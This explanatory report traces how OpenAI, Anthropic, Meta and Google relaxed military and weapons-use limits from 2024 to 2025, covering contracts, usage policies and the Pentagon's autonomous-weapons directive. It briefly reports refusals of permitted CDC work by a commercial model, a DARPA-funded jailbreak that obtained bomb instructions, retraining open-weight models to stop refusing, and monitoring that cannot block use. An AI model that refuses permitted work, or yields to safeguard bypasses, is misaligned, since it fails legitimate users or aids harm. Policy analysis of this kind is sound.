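# How AI companies dropped their bans on military and weapons use, 2024 to 2025

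## How AI companies limit what customers may do

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four American AI companies loosened their rules on military use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, deleted its ban on military use. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Meta, the publisher of the Llama models, added exceptions for governments. Google withdrew a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The wording of company rules matters because, as the procurement law scholar Tillipman argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the rules on military AI in the United States come increasingly from agreements between the government and individual companies, and less from statutes or regulations.

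### Pledges, usage policies and government exceptions

A company pledge is a public statement of what the company itself will not build or sell. Customers don't sign it, and the company can withdraw it by publishing a new version. Google's AI principles, first published in 2018, contained such pledges.

A usage policy sets rules for customers, who accept it when they sign up. It therefore binds them by contract, and the company can normally revise it for everyone at once. OpenAI's ban on military use was part of its usage policy, so deleting the ban changed what OpenAI's customers could do, whereas Google's withdrawal of its pledge changed what Google itself might build and sell.

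A government exception is a contract term that lets a particular government customer do something the general usage policy forbids. All other customers stay under the general policy. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025) had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", Anthropic's term for using weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

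Formally, both sides must agree to change a negotiated exception. But Tillipman points out that the government has powers ordinary customers don't, such as the power to end a contract whenever it chooses and to direct changes to the work.

### Refusals and monitoring

Companies also build limits into the technology. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon made many of the details public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists training, monitoring and the usage policy as three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude.

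AI companies train models to refuse some requests, and filters around a model can have the same effect. Refusals are less dependable than a written rule because a model may decline harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, even when its trainers did not intend this.

Monitoring means automated checks on prompts and outputs. On commercial Claude, these checks run in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, Anthropic's dedicated models for national security customers, the system records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything.

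A written limit can therefore exist without a technical one. The court called Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the department used the model, so it would have had to learn from someone else if an officer broke the rule on autonomous warfare. These facts come from Anthropic's own filings, and the Pentagon offered no evidence against them. They helped Anthropic's case because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage a model during an operation.

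A model can also refuse uses that the developer's terms allow. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into refusals because it was using Anthropic's general commercial model and not Claude Gov. The court described no breach of Anthropic's terms by the agency, and Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to resolve the refusals. Tillipman raises a harder case, in which a contract grants "any lawful use", meaning every use that the law allows, but the developer's filters block some of those uses. She considers it unresolved which provision would prevail.

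Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Changing the model's behavior requires training a new one to replace it. Before the Pentagon approves a new model for operations, its own staff and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. A government that wants to use a model in ways ordinary customers may not therefore needs both a contract that permits those uses and a model that will not refuse them before deployment begins.

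### Four routes to a military user

Whose rules apply, and what the developer can see, depend on how the model reaches the person using it.

Under a direct contract, the developer and the department negotiate the terms with each other. How much the developer can see of the model's use depends mostly on where the model runs. OpenAI says that under its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, its models run only in the cloud and it keeps control of access and monitoring, which would let it check or block a use as it happens. A developer that hands over a model to run on the government's own network can't see how it is used unless the contract provides for that.

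A **cloud reseller** hosts the model and sells access to it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models and Amazon with Anthropic's. The customer's agreement is with the reseller, so the developer has to apply its usage policy through the reseller's terms. The developer sees only what its arrangement with the reseller allows. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. The partners agreed to Anthropic's Pentagon-specific policy, and Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts.

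**Integrator.** A contractor builds the model into a larger system that it supplies to the government. Claude reached classified networks this way, inside the Maven Smart System of the software company Palantir. Several contracts then link the developer to the user, and the most important may be the commercial agreement between developer and integrator, to which the government is not a party. In the Anthropic dispute, for example, Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, complained in a March 2026 memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during military operations. To show that the use was permitted, he cited the terms of Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor.

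An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The license sets the written limits, but the developer receives no prompts and no record of use. A capable user can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Meta's 2024 exception therefore mainly gave governments permission to use models that were already in circulation.

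A developer that discovers a forbidden use could in principle end the contract and withdraw its model. Tillipman doubts that this is much of a safeguard, because the use has already happened by then. Withdrawal may also be impossible. She cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum under which a company cannot withdraw a deployed model from military use on its own, even over safety concerns. Neither a developer nor a government order can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

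### Other transaction agreements

A company's options when it believes the government has broken its usage limits depend on the legal form of the contract. Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, which supplies standard clauses. The Contract Disputes Act lets the contractor bring a claim, but the process is slow. The contractor usually has to keep doing the work during the dispute, and if it wins, the remedy is usually money.

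An other transaction agreement is a defense contract, often for a prototype, that falls outside these purchasing rules. According to the Pentagon's guide, the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to such agreements. Termination rights, dispute procedures and remedies exist only if the parties negotiate them. A company can therefore obtain a restriction that no standard clause contains, but if the agreement leaves out a way to enforce it, the purchasing rules do not provide one.

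Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, was an "other transaction agreement." Tillipman wrote in March 2026 that much of the reporting suggested other AI deals took the same form, but that OpenAI had not said whether its new agreement did. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company's limits are enforceable without knowing the form of its agreement and seeing the full text.

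Some laws limit what the government may do regardless of its contracts with AI companies. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 regulates surveillance for intelligence purposes. A contract can repeat these limits or go beyond them. The disagreement is over how far the laws reach. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and the government is usually the first to interpret what the law allows.

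### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The main American text on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy the department can rewrite itself. The term "autonomous weapon" has no agreed international definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. The directive defines it as a weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can step in and stop an engagement, though the directive then calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but tanks of a certain model do not.

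Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives examples that distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, is autonomous because it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, could keep flying and identify targets after losing their radio link, but they were semi-autonomous because operators had selected the target groups. Policy can also limit a weapon to less autonomy than its technology allows. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator still had to approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

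The boundary quickly becomes unclear in practice. For example, a commander might send a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definitions do not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that most autonomous weapons pass two senior reviews. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects the misunderstanding that the original 2012 version did either.

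The first review comes before formal development and the second before the weapon enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or request instructions. They also check the legal review, the plans for realistic testing and, later, the test results.

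Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones, if they select equipment and not people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons.

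A weapon barred by Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare could therefore be allowed under Pentagon policy, provided it passed review. The policy's strictness depends heavily on the word "appropriate", which has lacked a clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The vagueness is deliberate. American diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that the appropriate level of judgment changes with the circumstances. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the review process into law and specify more of its requirements, including a way for operators to stop a weapon and records of how it selected its targets.

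For language models, the directive's scope may matter more than its definitions. Models such as Claude are more likely to summarize intelligence or propose targets than to steer a missile, and such a planning tool is not obviously a weapon system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal to make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or supports operational planning. The proposal suggests that its sponsors found the existing rules insufficient.

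The publicly available version took effect on January 25, 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the secretary of war to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum, and that the Pentagon had already announced an update. The deadline passed in early September. No new version appears in news coverage up to early December 2026, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity.

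## OpenAI removes its ban on military use, January 2024

In 2021, OpenAI's usage policy did not allow any military use, according to *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* by Shoker, who joined the company that year and led its geopolitics team for about three years. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) applied to "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services", and the company could suspend or close the accounts of repeat offenders. The policy disallowed "activity that has high risk of physical harm". An appendix to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces two examples OpenAI gave of such activity, "weapons development" and "military and warfare".

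On January 10, 2024, OpenAI published a rewritten policy that no longer contained the words "military and warfare". OpenAI now told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", and its examples of harm were to "develop or use weapons", injure people, destroy property and break into computer systems. OpenAI's changelog entry for that day mentions clearer wording and more guidance for particular services, but not the military. The deletion went largely unnoticed until January 12, when The Intercept published *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

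The rule on weapons became slightly broader, since the old example covered only weapons development. OpenAI now judged all other military uses as it judged any other customer's, by whether they caused harm.

### What the new wording allowed

The new policy most clearly allowed office work. On a strict reading, the old policy prohibited a supply officer from using ChatGPT to draft an order for tents, but the new one did not. Military staff were probably doing such work already, because The Intercept found custom versions of ChatGPT that American personnel seemed to be using to speed up paperwork. Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, mentioned budgeting tools to Verdict as another office use. An order for artillery shells is a harder case. The January 2024 wording prohibited developing or using weapons but did not clearly forbid buying them.

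The military could now also use OpenAI's models for some intelligence analysis. The Information listed helping analysts interpret data among the newly permitted uses, along with writing software. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supports American combat operations, had already speculated openly about using ChatGPT to help its analysts. But OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that its policy still ruled out "communications surveillance". The policy therefore probably allowed analysts to use the models to summarize reports on the ships in a foreign port, but not to sort through intercepted phone calls. It is unclear how OpenAI would have treated a summary that drew on both.

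The new policy was least clear about targeting support. An officer might ask a model to rank 20 buildings by their importance to an enemy's air defenses. The model would not design a weapon, and pilots would later bomb the buildings without using it, but its ranking would help them injure people and destroy property, both of which the policy forbade. When The Intercept asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say.

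OpenAI still prohibited everyone from using its tools to design weapons, and Felix confirmed that this included the military. But it is hard to decide what counts as part of a weapon. A missile's guidance software clearly does, but the network that carries a commander's orders to the missile crew might not, even though the crew cannot fight without it.

### OpenAI's reasons

Felix first described the change as editorial. He said OpenAI wanted "universal principles" that were easy to remember and apply, because ChatGPT had everyday users all over the world who could by then also build their own versions of it. In a later email, he wrote that OpenAI had also made the change because it wanted to pursue some national security work, and he cited a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

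In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 16, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company was contributing to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build software that repairs security flaws automatically (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools*, 2024). She said it had also held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. She called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it would have excluded such projects.

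The DARPA work exposes a weakness in the old wording. Repairing open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on harms nobody, but DARPA is part of the Department of Defense. OpenAI told The Washington Times that nobody could be sure whether the word "military" covered such cases. Still, the example supports a smaller change than the one OpenAI made, since the company could have added exceptions for defensive cybersecurity and veterans' health and kept the rest of the ban.

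The ban had not kept OpenAI out of the DARPA project either. DARPA announced the challenge in 2023, and within a week of the policy change OpenAI said it was already working on the project. The policy applied only to customers, so OpenAI was not necessarily breaking its own rules. DARPA's staff and the competitors did need clarity about the rules, because they were users of the models.

### Three objections

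Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that warned about military use. She told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law, whereas the old one had disallowed weapons development and warfare outright. Much of what armies do is lawful, so a policy based on legality permits a great deal. She also expected language models' bias and factual errors to make military operations less precise and increase civilian casualties.

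Felix's statements partly address this objection. The policy still banned every user from developing weapons, whether or not the work was lawful. Khlaaf's point about legality therefore applies more to the deleted words "military and warfare" than to weapons. OpenAI gave The Intercept no answer about the reliability of its models in war.

Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor of the anthropology of science and technology at Lancaster University, thought the word "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as its product was not itself a weapon in a narrow sense. She called that distinction disingenuous, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix did not rule out her reading, and the company's partnership with a weapons company 11 months later came close to what she had described.

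The third critic, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, objected to the timing, given the use of AI in targeting in Gaza, and asked how OpenAI would enforce such vague language. The closest thing to an answer is a line in an OpenAI blog post, quoted by Verdict, which says the company monitors for new kinds of abuse because it cannot predict them all. Enforcement of the old rule was also in doubt, since in 2023 OpenAI was unwilling to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban on "military and warfare" as the Pentagon's interest in its models grew.

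### The Pentagon's access through Microsoft

Suchman and Myers West both pointed to Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Microsoft's cloud customers use OpenAI's models through a service called Azure OpenAI. In March 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with this service in 2023, when OpenAI's ban was still in force.

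According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that Azure OpenAI became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's own terms of service. The spokesperson did not say when the Pentagon gained access, but said the service was not approved for top secret work until 2025.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that its 2023 policy covered all users of its models. But Azure customers had their agreements with Microsoft, so if Microsoft's terms did not repeat the ban, the Pentagon's testers broke no rule that applied to them. Microsoft's statement suggests this but does not confirm it, because the spokesperson is not reported to have explained what the terms required of military customers.

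The ban probably did more to prevent direct sales than use. Besides the Azure tests and the paperwork chatbots, DARPA had paid for research on ChatGPT. Alvaro Velasquez, a program manager there, said in October 2023 that work he funded had bypassed the chatbot's safeguards and obtained instructions for making a bomb. The Washington Times asked OpenAI whether DARPA had violated its rules, and the company replied with its general explanation of the new policy. By contrast, OpenAI did not announce its own Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, until June 2025. Makanju's remark also suggests that the old wording had discouraged some people from proposing projects.

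The extent of military use in 2023 is unknown, but WIRED's sources described experiments, not operations. The Pentagon might have limited its use even without OpenAI's ban. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in November 2023 that the department had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, but that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to satisfy its ethical principles.

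### Case-by-case review and the Anduril partnership

By the autumn of 2024 OpenAI was seeking military customers, as Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported. On October 24, the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI described its formal process for choosing among possible projects. It said its product policy and national security teams assess each proposed use against the company's usage policy and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability (OpenAI, 2024).

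OpenAI's examples were mild. The company was already working with DARPA on network defense and with Los Alamos National Laboratory on bioscience, and the US Agency for International Development was using ChatGPT to reduce administrative work. In future, OpenAI might help with logistics, translation or the study of civilian harm. It repeated its ban on using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. But the four values are so general that an outsider could not have used them to predict which projects OpenAI would approve.

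Six weeks later OpenAI announced a project much closer to combat. It and Anduril, the maker of the Altius drone, planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's defense systems and its Lattice software to protect American and allied forces from drones. The aim was to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", according to the announcement in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reports that the plan included training OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations.

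*OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, published by The Decoder, reports that some employees objected to the partnership with Anduril and asked how OpenAI would stop others from turning the technology against crewed aircraft. They had reason to ask, because the announcement described aerial threats from "legacy manned platforms" as well as drones, even though the partnership's stated focus was on drones. Executives replied that the work was limited to defensive systems intended to save American lives, according to internal messages seen by The Washington Post, whose report Slashdot excerpts in *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI*. Other employees supported the deal. OpenAI said that its policy team had vetted the project, and it told MIT Technology Review that the partnership "is consistent with our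 policies", as Futurism notes.

The policy's ban on harm had no published exception for defense. Shooting down a drone normally involves using a weapon and destroying property, and the January 2024 text forbade both. OpenAI could answer that its models would only assess threats and the operators would use the weapon, which is roughly how a former employee described the work to WIRED. But that reading would let a model do most of the work leading up to a shot as long as someone else fires. OpenAI had either read "use weapons" narrowly or treated defense as an unwritten exception, and its public statements do not make clear which.

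### A ban that OpenAI can lift

OpenAI adjusted its policy in January 2025 to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws, and changed it more substantially that October. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) introduced a ban on national security and intelligence work without the company's approval. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), now in force, extends the ban to law enforcement.

| In force from | Rule on weapons | Rule on military and national security work |
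|---|---|---|
| February 15, 2023 | No "weapons development" | No "military and warfare" |
| January 10, 2024 | Do not "develop or use weapons" | "Military and warfare" deleted; general ban on harm applies |
| October 29, 2025 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | No "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" |
| November 20, 2026 | Same wording as in 2025 | No "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" |

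The rule expressly covers conventional weapons, so the word "procurement" brought the order for artillery shells under the ban. The approval requirement had a wider effect. Under the January 2024 wording, a military logistics office, American or foreign, could use ChatGPT for harmless work without special permission. Since October 2025, such an office has almost certainly needed OpenAI's approval. The policy thus became stricter than in 2024, and OpenAI could use it to refuse a customer it distrusted even if the proposed use was harmless. Unlike the 2023 ban, however, the new one allowed OpenAI to exempt customers it chose.

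Under the current text, which OpenAI announced on October 21, 2026, the company may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners. It considers the partner's identity, intended use and commitments, as well as the safeguards that apply. It may ask for written terms, and an approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. OpenAI gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as its example. Written terms of this kind for a government customer amount to a government exception.

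Companies that run platforms giving others direct access to OpenAI's models now also need prior approval. The Pentagon got access to the models through a similar Microsoft service in 2023, though whether Microsoft needs approval presumably depends on its own contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI does not list the restrictions it is willing to lift, but the ban on weapons use appears to be one of them. The policy links to OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published in July 2026. These principles do not exclude offensive military operations as a category. Targeting-related uses are also "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the targeting process require closer scrutiny. For an ordinary customer, the ban on weapons use would prohibit the same help, and the model would probably refuse to give it. In a test by The Intercept (2026), the consumer version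 of ChatGPT declined to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. The Intercept also reported that the Pentagon had hoped for a model that would refuse very little.

Under the principles, OpenAI will not support any partner in mass domestic surveillance, evading legal obligations or oversight, or making high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without "appropriate human judgment and accountability". OpenAI added in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that these limits also cover its existing work with the Department of War, which includes the February 2026 agreement on classified systems.

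As in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, much depends on the meaning of the word "appropriate". OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of a system's use, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time, but not to decide on each action the system takes. OpenAI might therefore allow a weapon that chose its own targets within those limits, if it judged the level of human authorization sufficient.

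A $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms tested the weapons rule again in early 2026. OpenAI's technology would turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting, according to sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported that the company considered the work consistent with its usage policy. Shoker replies that the policy supports more than one answer, depending on whether a voice tool counts as part of the weapon or as a separate product, the same question Suchman raised in 2024. Shoker thinks AI companies keep their military policies vague to preserve their leaders' options.

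OpenAI defends deciding one case at a time by comparing its principles to the common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent that clarifies the rules. Courts normally publish their judgments, however. OpenAI has promised to share its precedents within the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow, but has not promised to publish them.

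## Anthropic and Meta write exceptions for governments, 2024

When OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" in January 2024, the change applied to every customer, including the Pentagon, foreign armies and private security firms. Later that year, Anthropic and Meta kept their published bans but exempted governments they had chosen. Someone who reads only the public rules may not learn that anyone is exempt.

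### Anthropic's rules before June 2024

Anthropic had no general military ban to lift. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 15, 2023, does not contain the words "military" or "warfare". This was version 1.4, so an earlier version may have differed.

The policy barred all customers from using Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons" or to produce instructions for violence against people. It also barred businesses from using Claude for covert tracking, facial recognition or "battlefield management applications". The only law enforcement uses it allowed were office work for American police and some data analysis, such as searches for missing persons.

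In 2023, a military officer could therefore have used Claude to order tents, which a strict reading of OpenAI's policy prohibited at the time, but not to rank buildings for an air strike. Cases in between, such as software that plans ammunition deliveries, are harder to judge. Such software helps manage a battlefield, but Anthropic did not define "battlefield management" and placed the phrase in a rule about tracking people, which the software does not do.

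On May 10, 2024, Anthropic announced a rewritten policy, effective June 6. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explains new rules on elections, products for minors and high-risk advice, and says that police in more countries may use Claude for limited purposes such as summarizing documents. It does not mention armies, intelligence agencies or the removal of the verb "utilize" from the weapons rule. Anthropic evidently still considered the use of weapons forbidden, because it described its policy that way later in June, and the new policy also banned helping with "any act of violence".

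Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) exists in two versions with the same effective date, June 6, so the date doesn't show that the policy changed. One version, apparently the earlier, has no clause on governments. The other has a paragraph that allows Anthropic to adapt the restrictions in contracts with "certain governmental customers" to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that the contract's own restrictions and the safeguards are adequate to limit the harm.

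The clause is still in the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

| In force from | Rule on weapons | Exceptions for governments |
|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2023 | Do not "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons" | None mentioned |
| June 6, 2024 (without the clause) | Do not "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute weapons" | None mentioned |
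| June 6, 2024 (with the clause) | Same wording | Anthropic may adapt restrictions by contract |
| November 12, 2026 | Do not "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons", or develop or operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" | Same clause |

The current policy says it does not exclude any industry as such, so soldiers may use Claude for permitted work. Its weapons rules are much more detailed than those in the 2023 text. For example, ordinary customers may not use Claude to arm a drone or build a system for delivering weapons. The policy is looser than OpenAI's on purchases, because OpenAI bans all weapons procurement without approval, while Anthropic bans acquiring weapons illegally. An army clerk could therefore probably use Claude to order rifles. It is doubtful that the clerk could order artillery shells, because another rule bans acquiring explosive devices.

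### The exception for foreign intelligence

In June 2024, Anthropic announced that it had written contractual exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". It gave three examples: combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them. It also announced that US intelligence agencies could now get its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models through Amazon's cloud.

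The rest of the general policy continued to apply to these agencies. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a public help page dated March 16, 2026, names five prohibitions that remain:

- disinformation campaigns;
- the design or use of weapons;
- censorship;
- domestic surveillance;
- malicious cyber operations.

Anthropic has not said which rules in its general policy the exception lifts. The most likely is the rule against tracking a person's location or communications without consent. An analyst would not have needed the exception to summarize published reports on a foreign navy, but probably would have needed it to sort a suspected trafficker's intercepted messages with Claude. OpenAI had ruled out that kind of surveillance work in January 2024, so Anthropic apparently let selected agencies do work that OpenAI did not allow.

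Two of the remaining bans, on weapons and domestic surveillance, are hard to separate from the permitted work. Suppose Claude analyzes many reports and finds that tanks are gathering near a border. The same finding could help diplomats prevent a war or help artillery officers choose targets. Anthropic's exception covers the analysis, but its weapons ban covers some later uses of it. Foreign intelligence also includes messages between foreigners and Americans. The help page permits foreign intelligence and forbids domestic surveillance, but it doesn't explain how an agency should treat these messages.

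### How Anthropic selects agencies

The help page says Anthropic's evaluation of an agency includes five criteria:

- whether the models are suitable for the proposed uses;
- the agency's legal authorities;
- how willing the agency is to keep up a dialogue with Anthropic;
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes;
- the degree of independent and democratic oversight of the agency and its use of AI, including laws, regulations and public commitments.

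Under the criteria, agencies outside the United States could also qualify for the exception, including an allied democracy's intelligence service. The intelligence service of a state without independent oversight would presumably have trouble qualifying.

Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's criteria, because an agency's legal powers and its oversight by a legislature are usually public. That makes the list more informative than the four general values OpenAI published in October 2024. But Anthropic sets no minimum for any criterion and does not say how it weighs them, so it could accept an agency with strong legal authority and weak oversight, or the reverse. It also does not promise on the page to name the agencies it selects.

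The dialogue criterion probably matters more than it seems, because talking with an agency may be one of the few ways Anthropic can learn how Claude performs on a classified network. However, the agency decides what to disclose.

### The limit to AI Safety Level 2

The help page also says that "at this time" the exceptions policy applies only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines the levels and requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. An ASL-2 model may show early signs of dangerous capabilities, but it adds little to what a person could learn from a search engine or a textbook. ASL-3 is for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that can act on their own to a limited degree.

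In 2024 the limit was accurate, but it excluded none of Anthropic's models. The Claude 3 models of June were at ASL-2, as were the Claude 3.5 models that Anthropic supplied through Palantir that November. Anthropic's first model with ASL-3 protections was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, according to BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025).

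The statement has been difficult to verify since then. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement did not include their safety level. If any Claude Gov model is at ASL-3, either the help page is out of date or the policy it describes does not cover that model's contract.

Both are plausible. The sentence on ASL-2 repeats the June 2024 announcement almost word for word, which suggests Anthropic carried it over without revision. By March 2026, when Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon, it had also agreed to more than the page describes. The Pentagon's own policy permitted considerably more than foreign intelligence analysis, which the page gives only as an example. The page therefore does not strictly contradict the Pentagon's terms, but a reader would not guess from it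 how far Anthropic's exceptions could go.

### Claude through Palantir and Amazon

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that American intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform. Claude had become available on the platform earlier that month. Palantir ran the models in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, a Pentagon security rating for cloud systems that hold information classified up to the secret level. Amazon supplied the cloud infrastructure and the service for running the models.

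Palantir was the integrator, and its accreditation was one reason for Anthropic to work with it. In its press release, Palantir said that it and Amazon were among a limited number of companies with that accreditation. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) also says that companies experienced with the government's complex contracting requirements had an advantage as Washington adopted AI. Palantir called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments. During the 2026 dispute, Anthropic described itself as the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks.

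Most of the uses in the release are ordinary analysis, such as processing large amounts of data, finding trends and reviewing documents. The one closest to operations is helping officials make better decisions "in time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". That wording leaves decisions to people but does not specify which ones, so it could include a commander's decision whether to strike. The release's evidence of Claude's value came from business. Palantir said that an American insurer had used 78 AI agents, built on Palantir's platform and Claude, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

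The arrangement added defense agencies to the group of possible users. Anthropic's June announcement had concerned models for the intelligence agencies and for Amazon's government cloud, whereas the November release named defense agencies too. The release does not mention Anthropic's usage policy, so the public could not tell from it whether a defense agency on Palantir's platform could use the models only for foreign intelligence analysis.

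It is also unclear how Anthropic applied its five criteria there. The criteria concern the agency that uses Claude, but that agency was Palantir's customer. Anthropic could have approved each agency separately, or it could have agreed on terms with Palantir and left Palantir to apply them. The difference matters because Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the partnership would serve the US government "and its allies".

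### The ban in Meta's Llama licenses

Meta banned military use much more broadly than Anthropic did. Its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It also forbids any use subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for defense goods and technical data. Meta repeated these bans for later generations of the model.

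The policy lists military use among activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". Meta seems to apply the ban to harmless military uses too, although a lawyer could argue that this wording lets an army use Llama for tasks such as ordering supplies. When Meta learned that Chinese military researchers had built a question-answering tool on Llama, it said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorized, without asking whether the tool endangered anyone.

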